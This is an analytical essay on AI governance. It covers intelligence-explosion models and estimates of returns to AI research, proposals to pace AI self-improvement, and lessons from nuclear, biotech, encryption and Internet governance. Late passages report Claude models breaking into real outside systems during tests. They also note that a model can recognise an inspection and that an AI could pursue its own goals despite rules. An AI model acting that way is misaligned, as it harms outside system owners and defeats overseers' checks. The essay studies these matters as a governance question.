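In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

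Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because he gave a reason to think that each machine could build a better one, but not that the improvements would keep coming as fast. If each improvement took twice as long as the one before, progress would soon become very slow.

Yudkowsky took up this gap in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the central issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intellectual work a system gets back when it works on making itself smarter. Although Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that AI has no precedent, he looked to the evolution of the human brain, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs for evidence of how fast AI might improve. He gave no formula, but suggested that people on each side write down the curve of returns they believed in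 so that others could test it against history.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote down such a curve in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so progress can come only from better software. In their initial toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later one is faster still.

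The general version uses one number, $r$, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. To double capability once, researchers must multiply that total by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling also needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last. But the AI doing the research is now twice as capable, so it gets through the work twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives the length of each doubling relative to the one before:

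$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

When $r$ is 1, the two effects cancel and the pace of progress is constant. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly how long Eth and Davidson think AI software efficiency was taking to double in 2025, when people were doing most of the research.

| $r$ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
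|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 15 months |

If $r$ stayed at 2, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That can't happen, so $r$ must eventually fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability.

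The starting pace matters as much as $r$. The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so a company that automated its research would suddenly have far more researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that this could cut the doubling time to a month or two. If it is one month and $r$ is only 0.7, successive doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still becomes about 30 times more capable in under a year, which could be enough to overwhelm a regulator.

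### What r might be

Researchers can estimate $r$ before anyone automates AI research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch did this for programs that recognise images and got a central estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for solvers of logic problems.

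These figures are rough. Epoch used the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, and the figure for images measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the toy example depends on the compute needed to run one. The figures also leave out new abilities, which probably matter more than efficiency. Allowing for those, Eth and Davidson arrive at a best guess between 1 and 4.

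Eth and Davidson then lower their estimate of $r$ again to account for an objection. Over the period that Epoch studied, computing power grew every year, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. Much of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers may therefore have come from the additional chips. In that case, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But these workarounds take effort, and the revised range for $r$ is about 0.5 to 2.

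Training time raises a similar problem. A frontier model can take months to train, and it can't take over from its predecessor until training ends. But companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, they could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. If each run is shorter than the last, training delays the acceleration without preventing it. This is plausible, though nobody has tried it with the stock of chips held fixed.

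The revised range has 1 near its middle, so the model does not settle the main question. A companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), puts the chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%. The estimate rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build the chip factories too. All three figures assume that people do nothing to slow progress, and the paper describes itself as a rough research note.

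### The objection from slow experiments

Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, takes the point about experiments further. Cells take the same time to grow however clever the scientist is, so in Luuk's model intelligence affects only which hypothesis a researcher tests next. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability $b$, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction $q$ are good. The chance of a useful test is then $b + (1-b)q$. If a superintelligence has $b = 0.9$, an ordinary researcher has $b = 0.1$, and one hypothesis in ten is good, their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but with these values of $b$ it cannot exceed $0.9/0.1$, or nine times.

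Luuk's simulations support this, with advantages of 1.8 to 8.9 times for that pair. A perfect researcher still needed 902 units of time to make every discovery in a physical field, where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in a digital field, where each test took one.

The ceiling follows almost directly from the assumption that every researcher needs the same time for a test. But scientists differ in more than their choice of hypothesis. A better one may design a single experiment that settles five questions, or see from old data that no experiment is needed. Luuk also argues only against a catastrophe that unfolds within minutes to a couple of weeks and depends on inventions in the physical world. He accepts that purely digital fields escape most of the constraint, and AI research is largely digital. So the objection is better evidence of limits on what a superintelligence could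 quickly build in laboratories and factories than of limits on how quickly an AI could become superintelligent.

Luuk describes missing knowledge as a related obstacle, since nobody can reason their way to facts that no one has measured. This obstacle is also greater in some fields than in others. AI researchers can learn much of what they need to know by running programs, but drug companies can't.

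### Is AI research already speeding up?

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and sees results that outsiders don't, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, which is one of the few public numbers. According to the same page, full self-improvement, in which an AI develops its successor without people, hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable.

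Code is an input to research, though, so eight times as much code needn't mean eight times as much progress. Google DeepMind tried to assess the whole process, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was taking over some parts of the work while people remained involved.

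The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Some of the difference is verbal, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much weaker condition than AI that does the research alone. The situation may also have changed within a few weeks.

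The two statements could both be true even without such a change. If improvements get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to maintain its pace. AI might be supplying that extra effort, which would make it a major factor in progress without changing the rate of progress. So a steady trend is weaker evidence against self-improvement than it first appears, although it counts against the claim that a runaway has already begun.

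### Human review and proposals to slow down

In the row of the table where $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the fifth doubling starts after about 15 months and lasts around 46 days. A 60-day review begun then would describe software that had since doubled in capability. If the first doubling took one month, the software would double about six times in 90 days, a 64-fold improvement.

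*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem with an imagined twentieth century that runs ten times faster than the real one. In this version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. The speedup matters only because people would still think, argue and sleep at the old speed, so they would have to make the same number of decisions with a tenth of the time for each.

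Many people in the AI industry accept that AI could come to improve itself. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). The statement described these as tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and it had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, also put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

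Amodei went further in the autumn with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes American legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

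Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

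A wait of this kind gives reviewers time and keeps the newest model out of the self-improvement loop, so the figure of six doublings in 90 days wouldn't apply. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the proposal into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day version by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock don't think these waits would gain nearly that much time.

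The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving fast through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement takes off, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead that Anthropic is currently winning the race and that an industry shouldn't set its own speed limit.

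These criticisms are mostly about the size and source of the limit, so the proposal still matters to the no-precedent argument. Self-improvement removes the interval in which people review one version before the next arrives, but only if companies allow each new model to start on its successor at once. Natural processes set the pace of viruses and chain reactions, whereas company policy and law partly set the pace of self-improvement. A law can give inspectors another 90 days, but it can't stop a model from recognising an inspection, so Premise 2 is weaker for self-improvement than for planning.

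### Has anything like it happened before?

People have proposed several past cases of runaway or sudden progress as precedents. The most ambitious is Robin Hanson's history of economic growth, which he used as the reference class in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. Growth became roughly 280 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

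Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the ratios alone don't explain why there should be another. Davidson and colleagues attribute the acceleration to population growth, which added both farmers and people thinking of better ways to farm, so that doubling the population more than doubled the food supply (in their terms, $r$ was above 1). World population was 200 million at the start of the common era and took about 1,100 years to double. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

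The historical feedback loop between population and economic output is a precedent for growth that speeds up, and it also shows how such growth can end. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, well before food ran out, because people with more money and better medicine chose to have fewer children, so more output no longer produced more people. An AI company has every reason to turn better software into more AI researchers, so it would be unwise to expect the same ending unless somebody brings it about. The case also offers little guidance on control, because the acceleration took many centuries and nobody was in charge of it.

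The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies have jumped ahead of their own trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best guess at the trend by ten years or more, but the evidence was less robust. Nuclear weapons were the extreme case, with a jump in explosive power that Discover magazine put at about 6,000 years of earlier progress.

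AI Impacts' figure of ten in 37 probably overstates how common big jumps are, because the group went looking for them and at one stage paid members of the public $50 to $500 for examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids that bias by starting from a list of 50 technologies. It counts 12 big jumps and estimates that perhaps a third would survive closer study, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. It suggests that even this may be too high. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) likewise concludes that the chance of a big jump in any particular technology is low. It finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception uncompelling, though "not decisively so".

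These low rates measure how often a technology advances in one large step, not how likely an intelligence explosion is, though people sometimes cite them as evidence against one. In Eth and Davidson's model, each improvement is ordinary in size, and the danger comes from the shrinking time between improvements. A technology could go through the whole process without producing an event that AI Impacts would count. The AI Impacts study is useful evidence against a different fear, that a single discovery will give one laboratory a superintelligence overnight.

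The closest precedent is probably the use of computers to design computers. Engineers have laid out chips with software since the 1970s, and each generation of chips ran the programs that helped to design the next. Returns were high, with Davidson and colleagues putting $r$ for chip technology at about 5 in recent years, which would have produced dramatic acceleration in a closed loop. Instead, chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Computers did the calculations, but people still supplied the ideas, and the number of people grew slowly. Google describes AI research in 2026 in much the same way, with parts of the work automated and people still involved. The history of chips is a reason to expect fairly steady progress for as long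 as that lasts, but it includes no period in which computers designed chips without engineers.

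## Lessons from nuclear technology and other governed technologies

Physicists were arguing about who should know how to build nuclear weapons years before one existed. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with four technologies that people have tried to govern: nuclear technology, genetic engineering, encryption and the Internet. In the cases where control worked, there was something specific to restrict, such as a rare metal or a research grant. It is unclear whether AI has an equivalent.

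### Secrecy before the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could trigger the same reaction in another atom. After German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, Szilard asked other physicists not to publish measurements of the neutrons it released, because he feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in the spring of 1939.

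American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, including Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had wrongly ruled graphite out after testing impure samples and turned to heavy water, which was scarce, so withholding Fermi's result may have delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Katja Grace's 2015 case study, which Hatz summarises, rates the success of Leo Szilard's push for secrecy as limited or ambiguous.

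Secrecy of this kind needs a small group of people who trust one another and a result that outsiders can't easily get for themselves. Even then, it only delays the spread of the knowledge. As Vermeer points out, nobody can take back a nuclear secret once it is out, and a determined research programme can reach the same result without stealing anything.

AI companies can keep their methods secret, but their rivals are often close behind. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, which DeepSeek attributed partly to better algorithms, and it surprised senior officials in Washington. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a laboratory shouldn't put off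 safety research until just before it builds a powerful AI, because close rivals would leave it very little time.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and do all the dangerous nuclear work itself. Inspectors would then not have to decide whether a national enrichment plant was peaceful, because any such plant would be a violation. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and in 1949 it tested a bomb.

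The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who studied this period, find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support "can be tenuous and cynical", according to the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues returned to the case in RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025). According to Hatz, they concluded that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Whatever the technology, a country that is behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind, so China would probably see an American-led monopoly on advanced AI in much the same way.

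Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for help with nuclear power. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this deal became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both preferred a world with few nuclear states.

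In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired it, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. This is a success, but it's hard to know how much to credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy's figure was meant as a warning and may always have been too high. American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build bombs. Helping countries with nuclear power could also help them build bombs. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

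### Uranium and chips

Nuclear inspections worked as well as they did largely because of the physics of uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope needed for a bomb, and weapon designers want to raise that share to around 90%. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, so separating them takes a large and expensive plant. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of that isotope, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. To get that much, a country has to process at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and in practice a good deal more. Inspectors can measure what goes into and comes out of a plant, and look for radioactive traces where a government says there are none.

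*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and recommends that governments know where the most advanced chips are, track shipments and build location checks into the chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, support the general idea because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. However, chips differ from uranium in several ways, and a trained model differs from both.

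| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Weights of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to make | A large enrichment plant | A very advanced factory | Many chips running for weeks or months |
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes |
| How inspectors could find it | Radiation and traces | Sales records; satellite images of large data centres | No reliable way |
| Amount needed for a given result | Fixed by physics | Falls as software improves | One copy |
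| Civilian uses | Few | Very many | Very many |

A treaty that limits AI by the number of chips would face a serious problem, because the number needed for a given capability falls as software improves. At Eth and Davidson's rate of one doubling in software efficiency every six months, the same chips would do 64 times as much after three years. A rule that applied to clusters of 100,000 chips would then have to cover clusters of about 1,600 to catch the same capability. The amount of uranium needed for a weapon has not fallen in this way, so inspectors can keep using the 25-kilogram figure in their handbook.

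Even if the chip rules work perfectly, model weights can still be stolen by copying, and their owner may not notice because the original is still there. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) also argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other countries treat it, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually. Negotiators would therefore find it harder to agree on a threshold for AI.

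Chip controls still have some use. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. The comparison with uranium is strongest for training the next, more powerful model, which still takes a huge number of chips in places that are hard to hide, and much weaker for models that already exist. Training matters more for superintelligence, since nobody has trained one yet.

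### Asilomar and after

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe might escape and give people cancer. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the committee, later wrote that university and industrial laboratories had all complied.

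About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists. They agreed to resume the research under restrictions, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. For some experiments, containment included using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The US government put the recommendations into its research guidelines, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal funding.

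Vermeer attributes Asilomar's success to a small research community that agreed there was a risk and had a fairly narrow technical question to settle. However, the hazards people feared mostly did not appear, and officials later relaxed the rules. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause research and set conditions for restarting it, but not that doing so prevents disasters.

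Efforts to control gene editing in human embryos were less successful. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, which he had altered to resist HIV. Chinese regulations forbade this, and scientists had publicly asked for restraint. Some other researchers knew about the work and didn't stop it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. When a group of scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium, other leading scientists opposed it. By then the field was larger and more commercial, and people were arguing about ethics as well as safety.

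AI looks more like the second case. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs, and Vermeer notes that many signatories ignored it. In one respect the AI industry is easier to organise than biology was in 1974, because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. But those companies compete for customers and investors, and they have no common funder that could cut off their grants.

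### Encryption

Until the 1970s, strong codes belonged almost entirely to governments. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange messages that nobody else can read. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop federal funding of the research. After the organisers of a scientific symposium received a warning that their meeting might break arms export rules, Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA instead began to discuss the matter with academics in public, and for a while the two sides agreed on a limited form of security review.

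The agreement broke down as encryption became a commercial product. The government classed it as a munition and restricted exports of strong versions. Banks, hospitals and online shops needed those versions, and foreign companies were free to sell them. The export rules didn't cover books, so in 1995 supporters of the email-encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book that people abroad could scan to rebuild the program. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Court cases on free speech weakened the controls further, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

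Vermeer thinks the export controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the people who most wanted it, who may also have been the ones who most worried the NSA, got it anyway. American software companies lost sales. Weak "export-grade" encryption also stayed in ordinary software for years after the reason for including it had disappeared, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick websites and browsers into using it.

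Controls on encryption failed because there was nothing physical to guard. A single programmer with a home computer could write a strong encryption program from a published paper. Nobody can train a frontier AI model that way, so governments have a chance to intervene before training, which they never had with encryption. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is about as hard to control as encryption was.

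AI models can go through a stage that encryption software mostly lacked, in which a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. A single order was enough because Anthropic had not released the weights. If thousands of people had already downloaded them, no order could have recalled them.

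### The Internet

American government agencies paid for much of the early Internet and then largely left it alone. Engineers agreed on technical standards through memos called "Requests for Comment", which anybody could answer. The National Science Foundation ran the main network in the 1980s and handed it over to private companies in 1995. Vermeer thinks governance led by the private sector may not get any better than this.

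Standard-setting for the early internet worked partly because early failures did little damage. No hospital or power station depended on the network, so engineers could release something, see what went wrong and fix it. The people writing the standards also used the network and shared the academic habit of openness.

The drawbacks of the internet's early governance appeared later. In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: people can easily change a young technology but can't see what harm it will do, and by the time they can, the technology is hard to change. Vermeer's example is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A different early design might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments. Governments also gave up some power. The internet engineers' standards body once refused an American request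 to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier. Whether people see that as a drawback or a benefit will depend on how much they trust the authorities.

Some people want AI to follow this model. A joint statement Mozilla published in 2023 called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" as the way to make AI safe. Openness lets more people look for faults, but a developer who publishes dangerous weights can't get them back, whereas the Internet's designers could fix what they had released. AI developers also have less excuse for being unprepared, because people have warned about AI's dangers since the field began.

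### Which model fits

Vermeer applies the four cases differently depending on what AI turns out to be like. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical resources that inspectors can track, something like the nuclear system may suit it, including an "IAEA for AI". If AI poses little risk, governments can treat it as they treated the Internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the geneticists' approach, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules, and he regards encryption as a warning against aggressive controls.

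Since 2024, the evidence on cost has been mixed. Building the best models has become enormously expensive. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. But the best models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the best models overall, so a given capability doesn't stay expensive for long.

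It is now hard to argue that the risk from AI is minimal. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in attacks by people using AI tools, often cheap open models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The agency added that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks are a serious problem but not yet a shock like Hiroshima, and Vermeer doubts that governments will agree on strong controls while the worst risks remain speculative.

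Physical traceability depends on the stage, as the comparison with uranium showed, because inspectors can find a large data centre but not a copied file. So the conditions for the nuclear model hold fairly well for the next frontier model, and the conditions for the geneticists' model hold for capabilities that were at the frontier a year or two ago. This complicates the design of an institution because every dangerous capability starts in the first group and moves into the second, perhaps within a few years. An agency that delayed a capability would give everyone else time to prepare for it, but it couldn't keep the capability scarce for decades, the way the IAEA has helped keep nuclear bombs scarce.

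### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear restraint depended on deterrence as well as treaties. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had a good reason to attack. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version for AI, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

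A country that races to build superintelligence endangers its rival if it loses control of the system. If it keeps control, it also endangers the rival, because it may become powerful enough to dictate terms. The rival therefore has a reason to stop the project in either case. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally fire missiles. Knowing this, the first country might not make the attempt.

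Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage would be hard to prevent. Large data centres above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. They want both sides to keep their data centres vulnerable, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections to prevent attacks on those that are only running chatbots.

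Under mutual assured destruction, a government has to recognise that it has been attacked, but under the AI version it has to recognise that a rival is about to succeed. AI Frontiers argues that this is much harder. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they can easily miss a better algorithm, as American officials seem to have done with DeepSeek. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, and spies with enough access to judge a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

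As a hypothetical example of how common false alarms could be, suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies flag 9 of those 10, but they also flag a tenth of the 190 harmless projects, or 19. If a government attacked all 28 flagged projects, about two thirds of the attacks would hit harmless ones. Waiting for better evidence would avoid most of these mistakes, but the government might then act too late.

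In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the threats will exist anyway, and that the useful work is making them less likely to start a war. They may well be right about how governments would behave. That is a reason to take the danger of sabotage seriously, but it doesn't make deterrence stable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr instead favors having the two countries rely on mutual restraint and on making themselves harder to hurt.

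### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that electricity is a better guide to AI than nuclear weapons are. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the Internet, which changed most of the economy, but over decades and with people still in charge.

They distinguish inventing an AI method from developing products that use it, and both from the slow process of getting people to change how they work. Their main example is American factories. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners found that electrification alone saved them little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production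 lines, which also meant training and hiring people differently.

AI will probably spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the health-software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in detecting cases that doctors haven't yet noticed. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't freely test each new version around pedestrians.

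If AI follows this pattern, regulators will have time to react, and more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control depends on their views that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and that a sudden takeoff is not possible. For the same reasons, they don't explain how people would control a superintelligence.

They did make testable predictions, above all that AI will spread slowly through high-stakes work and affect the economy over decades. So far, the evidence on adoption supports them. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".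 But the essay came out less than two years ago, which is a short time to test a claim about decades.

Their claims about capabilities have aged less well. In 2025 they judged that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Their theory can explain part of this. They pointed out that the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours because it could play against itself without limit, and a computer can check code or a mathematical proof nearly as easily as a chess game. Unfortunately, AI research is also largely digital, so the speed limits they describe, like those in Luuk's model, are weakest there.

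They would answer that fast research isn't dangerous in itself, since they expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, not developing it. Events in 2026 make that harder to accept. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. No customer was involved, so slow adoption offered no protection.

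*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests other signs that AI is leaving the normal pattern. Systems would begin to improve themselves without human oversight, chips and energy would stop limiting AI, or AI would overwhelm labour markets and the law within months. Chips and electricity are still scarce at the end of 2026, and most workplaces are changing gradually. It is less clear whether the self-improvement sign has appeared, because people still direct the research but AI does a growing share of it.

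### Rules for people

Nearly every method of control in these cases works by influencing people. Inspectors visit enrichment plants because a government might cheat, and a company obeys export rules because it fears prosecution. The biologists of 1974 cared about their reputations and grants. Deterrence needs a leader who wants to avoid having a data centre destroyed. Uranium has no aims, so controlling the people was enough. An AI that pursued its own goals might still be a problem even if everyone involved obeyed the rules.

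Microbes and a computer worm did act without instructions in these histories. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s are probably the closest example here to alignment, because biologists made the organism itself safe as well as containing it. They could check their work by counting how many bacteria survived, and being counted did not change how the bacteria behaved. The worm was a program that the student Robert Morris released on the Internet in November 1988. It copied itself much faster than he had intended and disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, a sizeable part of the network at the time. Administrators disconnected their machines. The worm could not detect this response and adapt to it, and within days programmers had analyzed it and published fixes.

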